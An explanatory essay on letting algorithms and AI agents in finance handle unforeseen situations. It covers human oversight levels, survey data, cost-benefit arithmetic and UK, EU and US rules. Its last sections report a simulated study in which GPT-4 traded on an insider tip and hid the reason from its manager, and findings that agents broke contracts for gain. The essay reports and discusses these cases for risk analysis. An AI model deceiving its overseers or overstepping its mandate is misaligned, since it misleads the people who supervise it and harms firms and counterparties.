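# Letting algorithms handle unforeseen situations in finance: risks, limits and human review

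## What it means to let an algorithm handle the unforeseen

Banks, lenders, traders and payment firms use algorithms to decide loan applications, block suspicious payments, place orders on exchanges and move cash between accounts. Some of these programs follow rules that a person wrote. Others apply patterns that software extracted from past data. The newest, which the industry calls agents, receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it, usually using a language model connected to tools such as a payment system. All of them handle cases that come from outside the firm and that developers cannot list in advance. An unforeseen situation is a case, a change in the world or a way of reaching the goal that the developers did not plan or test for.

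A running program does something even with a case nobody anticipated. It approves the loan, declines it, passes it to a person, crashes, or leaves it in a queue. Even a crash or a queue has effects, since a payment that waits past the bank's cut-off time is late. A firm that switches a system on therefore gives it authority over unforeseen cases, whether or not anyone wrote that authority down. The written form of that authority is the mandate, which sets out the system's goal, the actions it may take and the limits on them. If the mandate has no clause for an unforeseen case, the outcome depends on whatever default a programmer left in the code, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose.

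Firms have always delegated tasks and run the risk that the delegate's aims differ from their own, as Jonathan Hall, the outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said of agents in a November 2026 speech summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A clerk usually notices when a file is strange, but most software can't detect this unless someone builds in a way to do so. The people who could have built it often work outside the firm. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published in October 2026, 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material came from third parties, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

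### Two invented systems

Two examples will recur. Both are inventions, with round figures for easy arithmetic.

The first is a consumer lender's model. It takes an application, estimates the probability that the applicant will default, and approves or declines the application. It processes 10,000 applications a day.

The other is an agent in a payment firm's treasury, the department that manages the firm's own cash. It makes about 400 transactions a day, paying suppliers and placing spare cash in overnight deposits. After subtracting the wages of the staff who check its work, it saves the firm $6,000 a day. That is $15 per transaction, or $1.5 million over a year of 250 working days. A single unrecovered payment of $1.5 million to the wrong account would wipe out a year's savings. With the lending model, no single loan matters much, but a flaw in the model affects every similar applicant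 until someone finds it.

### One strange application, four kinds of system

Suppose a lender receives an application listing an annual income of $2 million, ten times the highest in its records. The applicant may have sold a business, or he may earn $20,000 and have typed two extra zeros.

A system of fixed rules applies whichever rule matches. If the rule is "approve when yearly repayments are below 30% of income", an application that lists income with two extra zeros can pass at once. If no rule matches, the program runs its default branch or stops with an error. Anyone who can read the rules can work out the result beforehand. In *The Mills Review* (2026), Sheldon Mills, who led the review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, notes that many older systems, both rule-based ones and machine-learning models built for one task, behaved predictably once in use. This predictability is valuable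 to an auditor, but it does not protect an applicant who enters the wrong income.

A statistical model computes a score from a formula that it fitted to past cases. A very simple version of the lending model might use

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1 − 0.3 × (income in tens of thousands of dollars)

where p is the probability of default. An income of $50,000 gives −2.5 on the right-hand side and a default probability of about 7.6%. An income of $2 million gives −61, which is a probability of roughly 3 in 10^27. If the true income is $20,000, the same formula gives 17%. The arithmetic works equally well on all three inputs, and nothing in the output marks one of them as a guess far outside the data. Other designs fail differently. Banks also score credit with decision trees, as the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) records,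 and a tree would simply put the $2 million applicant in its top income group and treat him like someone on $200,000.

Systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) take an action, receive a numerical reward and shift towards the actions that earned more. A system that sets credit limits, for example, estimates the profit that will follow from each possible limit and picks the limit with the highest estimate. It has corrected those estimates many times for ordinary applicants but never for the $2 million applicant. Some of the estimates for that applicant are therefore too high and others too low, and a system that picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high. The less the system has learned about a situation, the more its choice reflects its own overestimates. If the firm lets learning continue after release, the system may also experiment on some applicants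 by trying an unusual limit partly to gather information. Mills makes the broader point that any model that keeps updating in use can respond sooner to change but is harder to test and audit.

An agent works out its response when the case arrives. It might request a payslip, search a company register for the sale of a business, refer the case to a member of staff, or change the income field to $20,000 and carry on. That change could well be correct even if no one at the lender meant to allow it. The agent can do anything its tools and permissions allow, and a developer cannot determine all its possible responses by reading the code. Mills describes a genuine agent as one that chooses its own method and tools and decides when to ask a person. Referring a case to staff is then also the agent's choice, unless separate software forces it. Mills also warns that models may answer similar questions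 differently, so two applicants with the same typing error could receive different treatment.

Without a check that someone added for the purpose, only the agent could work out what the two extra zeros are, so agents are not necessarily the worst of the four at handling surprises. But the freedom that allows an agent to respond sensibly also allows it to respond in a damaging way. A firm also cannot rely on a product's label to tell which kind of system it has bought. Mills observes that vendors increasingly apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy.

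### Three ways for a situation to be unforeseen

The $2 million application is an unfamiliar input, a case unlike anything in the training data. It at least looks odd, and a check called a novelty detector can in principle score how much it differs from that data.

A harder problem arises when the inputs look normal but the conditions behind them have changed. Say a large employer in one town announces that it will close. Its staff apply for loans with the same salaries and years of service as before, so the lending model gives them the same scores, but their chance of default has tripled. The model learned P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given the facts x on the form. That relation has changed, even though P(x), how common those facts are, has not. Statisticians call both this case and the unfamiliar input distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and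 the data it is now used on. But a lender cannot detect this kind by inspecting the forms. The evidence comes from borrowers who miss payments, and if that takes ninety days to appear, the model will have decided 900,000 applications by then.

An algorithm can find an unplanned route to its goal even when the data hasn't changed. Suppose the firm tells the treasury agent to maximise the interest it earns on spare cash. The agent finds that it can hold supplier payments until the last hour of the last permitted day. An extra $10 million on deposit at 4% a year earns about $1,100 a day, so the daily saving rises from $6,000 to $7,100. Each payment is valid and on time, but small suppliers who used to be paid in a week now wait a month, and some raise their prices or leave. The developers had assumed that the agent would pay promptly, but they never stated this.

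This last sort of surprise is awkward because it first appears in the accounts as success. An unfamiliar input can trip an alarm, and a broken relation eventually produces losses, but a manager who looks at the treasury agent's results sees a system that has improved. A good novelty detector protects a firm against unfamiliar inputs but offers little protection against the other two problems.

### Where the person stands

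Engineers and supervisors commonly describe human control by where people stand relative to the "loop" of deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system can act only after a person approves its proposal. A human on the loop watches the system act and can step in. A human out of the loop sets the terms beforehand and reads the results afterwards, too late to change any single decision.

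The number of decisions limits the choice. If staff spent three minutes on each of the lending model's 10,000 daily applications, they would need 500 hours a day, or about 63 people. Reviewing the treasury agent's 400 actions would take 20 hours, which a firm could staff, though this would reduce the saving. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to count on a person's consent to everything an agent does, a line quoted in *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a critical commentary on the speech by rationals. Firms had made a similar point at the Bank's roundtables in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants said agents challenge the whole idea of relying on such consent, and that several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

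Mills offers a finer scale, which he credits to work by Feng and colleagues in 2025. Its five levels are each named after the human's role. The right-hand column gives an invented example in which a supplier emails the payment firm to say its bank account has changed.

| Human's role | Division of work | The supplier's new account |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI is a tool that a person uses on demand | A clerk asks for a summary of the supplier's record, then decides and pays |
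| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Clerk and agent divide the checks between them and draft the payment jointly |
| Consultant | AI leads and recommends; the human gives guidance | The agent recommends holding the payment and asks the clerk's view |
| Approver | AI prepares or starts actions; the human authorises key steps | The agent prepares the payment and the clerk releases it |
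| Observer | AI acts continuously within agreed limits; the human monitors | The agent pays, and the clerk finds the payment in the log |

Mills expects few parts of finance to reach the fully autonomous end of the scale. The scale is also better applied to each use of a system than to the system as a whole, since the same treasury agent could need approval for each new payee but place overnight deposits without human supervision.

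The two upper levels are less secure in unforeseen situations than they look. An approver authorises the key steps, but somebody had to choose those steps in advance, and an action that no one imagined is unlikely to be among them. An observer is on the loop only if there is time to intervene, as when the firm can recall a deposit tomorrow. Instant payments are final within seconds, so a person monitoring them is effectively out of the loop.

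### How much firms have delegated

British surveys give the longest record of AI use in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), produced with the FCA, found that 75% of the 118 firms that responded used AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55% of the uses firms described involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. These figures are out of date because they largely predate AI agents.

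The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. DIGIT reports that 86% of the survey's 196 respondents used AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. All of the 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The hypothetical treasury agent would belong to that minority.

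The 2% figure for 2024 is a share of uses and the 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, so the match is a coincidence and does not show that nothing changed. A share of firms is also a poor guide to the volume of decisions, since the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the participating firms and not the sector.

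The 46% probably matters more here than the 2%. An agent that acts within preset rules has narrow authority over the cases its rule-writers anticipated. Its response to any other case depends on how the rules treat cases that fit none of them, and the published percentages do not separate agents that stop from agents that carry on.

Other counts vary widely. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found 81% of financial firms adopting AI at some level. For agents specifically, Breeden cited a figure of 52% of firms in June 2026, according to rationals, which describes those firms as experimenting. Mills also puts the share above half, including pilots, and adds that most deployments remain limited in scope and subject to human oversight. In Hong Kong, a survey that ran from January to July 2026 found 13% of institutions using agents and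 56% planning to, as reported in HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The outlier is a June 2026 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. CIO Dive reports that it found 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, or about 58% of all firms, compared with the Bank of England's 2%. The two surveys probably define "autonomy" differently, since differences in the samples could hardly produce a gap of that size. One survey probably counts any action taken without a click of approval, and the other only agents that both start and complete actions with little human involvement.

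In trading, too, it is often unclear which systems "AI" refers to. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. Yet the Financial Stability Board lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI in capital markets, and at those speeds no person approves each order. Both statements can be true if the banks and funds mean only newer systems that would choose what to trade and why. Older algorithms are already allowed to trade in market conditions that their developers never tested.

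## Deciding what to delegate and who answers for it

A firm has to decide task by task what to delegate to a system, considering the nature of each task and the harm a mistake would cause. It also has to settle who will answer for the result, because a regulator cannot fine a program.

### Six questions about a task

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, the economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) propose six criteria for judging whether AI suits a task. They wrote the criteria for regulators who might use AI in their own work, but with small changes they also apply to firms. The questions below apply them to the two invented systems.

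| Question | Lending model | Treasury agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data to learn from? | Plenty on ordinary applicants, little on a deep recession | Plenty on routine payments, almost none on a bank failure or a new kind of fraud |
| Are the rules fixed? | Mostly; credit policy changes slowly | Mostly; contracts and bank cut-off times rarely change |
| Are the objectives clear? | Fairly clear: predict who will default | Clear on ordinary days only |
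| Could one employee decide this alone? | Yes, for a small loan | Yes for an approved invoice, no for a new payee |
| Can the firm hold a person responsible? | Yes, if one manager owns the model | Harder, if a vendor's model chose the step |
| How bad can a mistake be? | Small for one loan, large for a flaw that repeats | Up to all the cash the agent can reach |

Large financial datasets usually describe mostly ordinary times. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, suffers a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If every year carried that risk independently, a lender with ten years of records would have a 79% chance of having no crisis year in them. Its model could be trained on millions of loans and still have no data on the conditions in which the lender would lose most.

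Fixed rules can mislead in a similar way, because people adapt to them. Danielsson and Uthemann rely on Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. If brokers work out that the lending model favours applicants with long service in one job, they will coach applicants to claim it, and length of service will stop predicting repayment even though the lender's policy has not changed.

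Danielsson and Uthemann note that financial institutions maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of a thousand and try to survive on the other one. At 250 working days a year, that is one day in four years. On such a day the payment firm wants its cash within reach at the safest bank, even at no interest, but an agent told to maximise interest would move it to whichever bank paid the most.

A firm should give a system no authority that it would withhold from a single employee. If a clerk may pay an approved invoice but needs a second signature to add a payee, the same can hold for a payment agent. This rule is only a start, because a clerk who misreads a policy makes the mistake a few dozen times before a colleague notices, while a lending model can repeat it thousands of times in a day.

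Danielsson and Uthemann also rate some regulatory tasks on their criteria. They rate fraud control, compliance and consumer protection as best suited to AI because these tasks have ample data, clear objectives and small consequences. Handling the failure of a large bank scores badly on nearly every criterion. The ratings are their own judgement, and they set no weights or pass mark. A firm that simply averaged the scores could approve a task that does well on the other five criteria but could bankrupt the firm, so it seems safer to let a bad score on consequences rule a task out. The ratings also describe the routine version of each task. Even if there may be ample data on fraud in general, there is little on a scheme invented last week.

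Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that using AI only for advice makes as much difference as people hope, though many firms would rather do that than go through this exercise. If a system presents one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, the person in charge has little choice but to take the sensible one, and may have no independent way to check either. A firm whose staff nearly always follow a system's advice should therefore apply the six questions to that system too.

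### Reversibility and the cost of not acting

The six questions cover how bad a mistake can be, but not whether the firm can undo it. The treasury agent's overnight deposit normally comes back the next morning, so a poor choice of bank costs one night's interest unless that bank fails. An instant payment to a fraudster is lost within seconds. The two actions deserve different treatment even if they involve the same sum and the same account.

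A lender can withdraw a mistaken loan approval until it pays out the money, but a mistaken refusal can be harder to reverse. The applicant may since have borrowed elsewhere at twice the rate, and a later apology doesn't repair that. The refusal doesn't appear as a loss in the lender's accounts, and the lender will rarely learn of the mistake because it never sees whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

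Stopping can also cost the firm money. Suppose the agent doubts the account number on a $50,000 invoice. If it pays the wrong account, the firm loses the whole sum, but if it holds the payment, the firm owes a $500 late fee. Holding is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a wrong account exceeds 500/50,000, or 1%. Now suppose the $50,000 is interest on a bank loan, and missing the deadline would put the firm in default and cost it $200,000. Holding would then cost more than losing the payment, so on these figures no amount of doubt about the account justifies it. The firm would do better to get a person on the phone before the deadline.

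"When in doubt, stop" is therefore a poor rule for a whole system. For each task, the firm has to choose a fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot decide normally.

### When delegation pays

Suppose the treasury agent's tasks pass these tests. It saves S = $6,000 a day over n = 400 actions and gets q = 1 in 10,000 of them wrong, at a cost of c = $20,000 each. That is one error every 25 working days, or $800 a day on average, which leaves $5,200. If an unforeseen situation arises with a daily probability f and costs L, delegation pays when

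L < (S − nqc) / f

At one such event in 500 days, the limit is $5,200 × 500, or $2.6 million.

L should include only the extra loss from delegating, because a convincing fraudster can fool a clerk too. If the agent would lose $3 million in some event and the staff it replaced would have lost $1 million, L is $2 million and the agent still pays for itself.

The firm can measure the rate of ordinary errors. It should see about ten in 100,000 actions a year. If it sees a hundred, the true rate is nearer 1 in 1,000, errors cost $8,000 a day, and the agent loses money even without unforeseen situations. The frequency of unforeseen situations is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it.

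| One unforeseen situation in | Delegation pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 100 days | $520,000 |
| 250 days | $1.3 million |
| 500 days | $2.6 million |
| 1,000 days | $5.2 million |
| 2,500 days (ten years) | $13 million |

A year without incidents only loosely limits the estimate of how often they occur. Over 250 working days, the chance of no incidents is (1 − f)^250, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 1.2%. A clean year is thus compatible with a true frequency of one incident in 83 days, at which the break-even cost is only about $433,000. To rule out anything more frequent than one in 500 days with the same confidence, the firm would need about 1,500 days without incidents, or six years. The agent would also have to stay the same throughout, yet Mills counted more than 20 releases of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, between starting his review in late 2025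 and publishing it in July 2026.

Uncertainty about the frequency also lowers the break-even by itself, so a manager who has only a vague idea of the frequency should accept a smaller possible loss than one who knows it. Suppose he thinks the event is equally likely to come once in 100 days or once in 900 days. He might average the two intervals, enter 500 days in the formula and get $2.6 million. But losses depend on the average frequency, which is half of (1/100 + 1/900), or once in 180 days, so the correct limit is $936,000.

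These calculations use averages, and a firm can go bankrupt on a bet with a good average. A payment firm with $2 million of capital should not accept a possible loss of $2.5 million, even if the formula allows it. A loss cap helps because it replaces an unknown L with a number the firm has chosen. If the agent cannot lose more than $500,000, delegation pays as long as such events happen less often than once every 96 days.

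### Precaution and the industry's reply

The formula also counts only the firm's own losses. Suppose an event costs the payment firm $1 million and its suppliers and customers another $4 million. The firm compares its $1 million with the break-even of $2.6 million and goes ahead, although the total loss of $5 million is nearly twice the break-even.

In *Driverless Finance*, Allen (2020), a law professor, argues for precaution because financial crises bring unemployment, poverty, illness and early deaths to people who had no part in the decisions that caused them. By precaution she means that policy should lean towards avoiding serious harm even when nobody can state its nature or probability. She wants regulators to presume that the benefits of precaution exceed its costs, but she does not ask firms to prove that an algorithm is riskless.

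Allen argues against waiting for evidence before introducing rules, using a comparison with driverless cars. A fleet of cars meets odd situations one at a time, over many miles, and the software can improve after each. Rare events in finance tend to arrive all at once, sometimes decades after the last crisis, which leaves algorithms no time to learn. Proof that an algorithm behaves badly in a crisis would therefore come only when a crisis happens. Allen adds that rules become harder to introduce with time, since an established industry has more power to resist them and engineers find it harder to change a working system than one still being designed.

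Her proposals include having regulators approve financial algorithms before use, training on invented worst cases, building circuit breakers into self-executing contracts, and creating a power to undo erroneous transactions. She would accept lighter record-keeping for smaller firms. She states that her article is not an even-handed account of costs and benefits, because others had already written at length about the benefits.

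GFMA (2026), a trade body for large banks and capital-markets firms, responded in July to the Financial Stability Board's draft of the sound practices. It supports the draft and particularly welcomes its recognition that not adopting AI can create risks. It argues that replacing an existing process with AI should not automatically count as an increase in risk, that a low-risk internal tool should not need the same paperwork as a system that affects customers, and that regulators should not require human oversight "in all circumstances". For lower-risk uses, it thinks automated checks and alerts may work better than a manual review that adds nothing.

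GFMA gives no figure for the cost of not adopting AI. In the treasury example, refusing the agent costs the firm $5,200 a day, or $1.3 million a year, to avoid an event that may never happen. Fraud is probably the best real example of how not adopting AI can hurt a firm. Mills expects AI to make attacks faster, cheaper and more persuasive, and argues that defences must develop at least as quickly. A bank that kept its old fraud controls out of caution could end up with more risk than it started with.

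GFMA also has a good argument against relying on approval before use, since an agent's capabilities can change after the firm deploys it. If a regulator approved the treasury agent in January and the vendor replaced the underlying model in March, the approval would apply to a system that no longer exists. GFMA concludes that firms need continuous monitoring as well. Monitoring is sensible, but it does not answer Allen's argument about rare events, because a monitor can only record what has already happened. GFMA lists correlated failures during market stress among the risks still to evaluate, and it wants authorities to treat dependence on a few AI providers as a system-wide problem rather than one for each firm. Allen's argument is strongest on these risks, which no single firm's break-even will include.

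The proportionate approach seems right for a task where one firm's possible loss is capped and reversible, such as placing overnight deposits at approved banks. Requiring formal approval by a regulator would probably cost more than it could save. Allen's presumption seems the better starting point when many firms give agents the power to take irreversible actions at about the same time. British regulators may still have time to act early, as she wanted, since few firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey expected to give agents that power within a year.

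### Who answers in the UK

British law holds named people responsible as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank, an insurer or another covered firm has a written statement of what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can act against her personally, but it must show that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. A manager responsible for a lending model is therefore not liable for every error it makes, but the regulator could act against her if she let it run without finding out how it would handle an application unlike any in its records.

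According to Mills, no firm argued for changing this arrangement, though many are working out how to comply as they automate more. He warns that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year who should be accountable for harm caused through AI (*UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*, The Independent).

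The FCA's guidance on agents followed on 24 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that the FCA expects the senior managers responsible for AI in each business area to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and provide effective oversight. Possible sanctions include fines, bans on individuals, public censure and prosecution. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm has the same responsibility for a system whether it built or bought it, and must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has and how to control it under stress.

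The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, but these create no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them, which left staff with no clear way to raise risks as they emerged, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, Legal 500 reports.

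The test of reasonable steps partly closes a gap that worries Danielsson and Uthemann. They point out that a court can convict a rogue trader but not a rogue algorithm, and that a firm could profit from an algorithm's misconduct and then describe it as an innocent side effect. Under the British test, the manager answers for her preparations, regardless of the algorithm's intentions. She can still argue that no reasonable step would have prevented a truly unforeseen event. Her argument will be more convincing if she can produce a mandate, a record of the unfamiliar cases the firm tested, and the fallback it chose for the rest.

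Firms that hold only a licence under the UK's payment regulations have historically fallen outside the Senior Managers Regime. In the treasury agent's case, the payment firm answers to the FCA either way, but whether a named manager does too may depend on the firm's licence.

### Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act instead regulates by use. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, so the lending model would be covered if the lender had customers in the EU. Article 14 requires that high-risk systems be designed so people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and unexpected performance, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), override a result, and stop the system. The article does not require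 a person to approve each loan, but the oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Their scope is also disputed. GFMA cites a March 2026 opinion in which the European Central Bank asked lawmakers to exclude linear and logistic regressions from the high-risk class because people can readily interpret them. The simple lending formula shown earlier is a logistic regression, and it gives an absurd answer for the $2 million applicant even though anyone can read it. An exclusion based on interpretability would remove the oversight duty from models that can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

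The treasury agent is not on the high-risk list, because it manages a company's own cash and makes no decisions about individuals. The Act's strictest duties therefore apply to the system whose decisions are each small, but not to the treasury agent, which could lose a year's savings in one payment.

American bank regulators made a similar distinction in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to replace guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers the lending model but not deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic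 AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls on any tool or system the guidance does not cover, so the exclusion does not leave American banks free to use agents as they like. The footnote also keeps traditional statistical models and other non-generative, non-agentic AI within scope. If a bank ran the treasury agent using a statistical forecast of tomorrow's cash needs, the forecast would, on a plain reading, still be a model under the guidance, even though the agent acting on it would not be.

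The exclusion also removes less than it appears to, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve and its partners state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, and they expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Another footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that gave an agent unlimited access to its payment system would find that hard to defend as a sound practice, whichever document applied.

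There is now less specific guidance for the lending model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. It announced plans for a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

Meanwhile, supervisors are questioning banks directly. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026) cites unnamed sources who said examiners were applying existing rules on model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection to AI, and asking whether banks had kill switches, which halt a system at once. By October the questions had turned to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), also based on anonymous sources, reports that the three agencies want to know what limits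 banks place on agents, who approves and monitors their actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions, and how it would shut them down. A bank that cannot answer these questions has a problem with its examiners, even though there is not yet any US guidance on the right answers.

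## Setting goals for agents that choose their own means

A manager responsible for an agent controls it mainly through the goal and limits the firm writes down. Because the agent chooses its own steps, it can follow a badly worded goal exactly and still do something nobody at the firm wanted.

### Why every instruction has gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves unsettled what each party must do in some circumstances. All real contracts are incomplete. The parties cannot foresee everything, and a clause for each thing they can foresee would cost more to write than it is worth. Writing down some promises, such as a promise to think hard, is also useless because no court could check whether they were kept.

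A mandate has the same problem. Suppose the payment firm describes a day in its treasury with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the market for overnight deposits is open and whether the main bank's payment system is working. These facts can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. An employee who wrote one instruction a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly nine years to cover them all. She could save time with rules that cover many combinations, such as "if the main bank's system is down, pay nothing", but a rule like that assumes the other 19 facts don't matter. Her instructions would still leave out any fact she hadn't thought of.

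Employment works despite this because people fill the gaps in their instructions. A treasury clerk who hears "get the best rate on our spare cash" knows that wages and suppliers come first. She learned this from colleagues, from earlier jobs and from seeing what gets people dismissed. The law fills other gaps. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, an agent has implied authority to do what the task reasonably requires.

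Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with the problem of building AI that must work from an imperfectly specified objective. They find that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one, and that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and the position of third parties. Both could matter in a treasury. If the agent's vendor earned a commission from one bank, the agent might favour that bank's deposits and still meet a goal about interest rates, as long as the rates were equal. A bank that accepts a deposit from the agent cannot read the agent's mandate, and a court may well hold the firm to that deposit even if every manager would have refused it.

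An optimiser, a program that searches for the action with the highest score, has no such background unless someone builds it into the score. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, expect a machine with fixed objectives to behave unexpectedly in a highly complex environment. Human institutions pursue aims as vague as "keep the financial system stable" through separate departments, informal conversation and careful selection of staff, but nobody knows how to reproduce that in a machine. They were mainly concerned with AI that manages risk across the whole financial system. The treasury agent has a much narrower job, but it also has a fixed goal and a changing environment.

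### One instruction on a bad day

Suppose the treasury agent's only instruction is "maximise yield on idle cash". On a Tuesday morning the firm has $10 million in its account and another $8 million on deposit until Wednesday. Wednesday's bills come to $8 million and include the loan interest, which would cost the firm an extra $200,000 if paid late. In the agent's calendar, the returning deposit covers those bills, so the $10 million in the account counts as idle. On a normal day the agent would place it overnight at 4%.

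At noon, the platform the firm uses to place and recover its deposits closes without warning. The agent looks for somewhere else to put the money and finds a bank that takes deposits directly, at 5% for 30 days with no early withdrawal. It places the full $10 million there. On Wednesday the platform is still shut, so the $8 million does not come back. The firm has no cash for its bills and defaults on the loan.

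The agent followed its instruction throughout. The cash was idle according to the calendar, and 5% was the highest yield on offer. The agent had never tried to make a long deposit, so nobody had banned them.

Let U be the quantity the firm wrote down, here the interest, and V the value of the result to the firm. If the platform stays shut for five days, the two options compare as follows.

| Action on Tuesday | U: interest over 30 days | Cost of default | V: value to the firm |
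|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 30-day deposit at 5% | $41,100 | $200,000 | −$158,900 |
| Wait five days, then return to overnight deposits at 4% | $27,400 | None | $27,400 |

The agent ranks the options by U and takes the deposit. It gains $13,700 in interest and leaves the firm $186,300 worse off. On ordinary days U and V rank the available actions in nearly the same order, so even a long run of good results would not have revealed the difference. The closure removed the agent's usual option and also made cash in the account far more valuable. Financial shocks often do both, because an event that shuts a market also tends to make firms want their money back.

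A clerk could make the same mistake, but she would compare fewer options. Suppose that one in every 1,000 ways of placing the cash is harmful, allowed by the wording and earns more than the intended choice. If the clerk compares ten options, she has about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one like this. An agent that compares 2,000 has about an 86% chance, and if it finds one it will choose it, because that option has the highest score. The calculation makes the crude assumption that the options are independent, but a loosely worded goal does become more dangerous as the agent's search improves.

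### Whether a language model would do this

The treasury agent runs on a language model, which is not a pure optimiser. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it presumably about companies that ran out of cash. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, is optimistic about how models read contracts written by people. It compares a contract to a radio signal with enough redundancy for a listener to rebuild the lost parts, and considers models superb at this rebuilding. If that holds for mandates, the agent would probably infer that a treasurer who asks for yield does not want her cash locked up during an outage.

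But an agent can understand what a manager wants and still not do it. The best-known experiment on this is described in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (November 2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research. They put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in charge of stock trading at a simulated company. The model received an insider tip about a lucrative trade and made the trade, even though it knew that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason, though nobody had told it to lie. The researchers also tried removing the private notes in which the model reasoned, changing the instructions to discourage misconduct, and varying both the pressure on the model and the apparent risk of getting caught.

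*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes what this demonstrates. The prompt cast GPT-4 as an investment manager in a story that already contained a tip, a target and a boss, and the model continued the story. The paper argues that this proves a model can produce a coherent sequence of deceitful acts by a fictional character, but not that the model formed its own aim to deceive. It also points out that the system instructions, which ranged from permissive to strongly discouraging, substantially changed how often the model made the trade. Finally, it objects that the experiment recorded only the text the model produced. A model picks its words partly at random from weighted possibilities, and the experiment did not measure how strongly it favoured the deceptive answer over the truthful one.

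These are good objections to a claim about the model's motives, but they reassure a firm much less, because a firm that deploys an agent also gives it a role, a target and a boss. If a real agent traded on a tip and hid the reason, the regulator would not care much whether the idea came from the model or the prompt. The model's sensitivity to instructions is useful to whoever drafts the mandate, since wording can change the rate of misconduct. But for the same reason, a firm can infer little from one misconduct rate about an agent with different instructions, and even less from a rate measured on GPT-4 in 2023 about a model released in 2026.

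*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports newer evidence from agents that negotiated contracts with each other and then had to carry them out. The agents got less value from their contracts than a simple rule-based negotiator that makes concessions did. They tended to leave out contingencies, even though ordinary language let them include as many as they liked, and they broke contracts when doing so benefited them. The paper concludes that agents will probably need real institutional incentives to comply. It adds that without such incentives, the people behind an agent may also encourage it to break a contract for extra profit.

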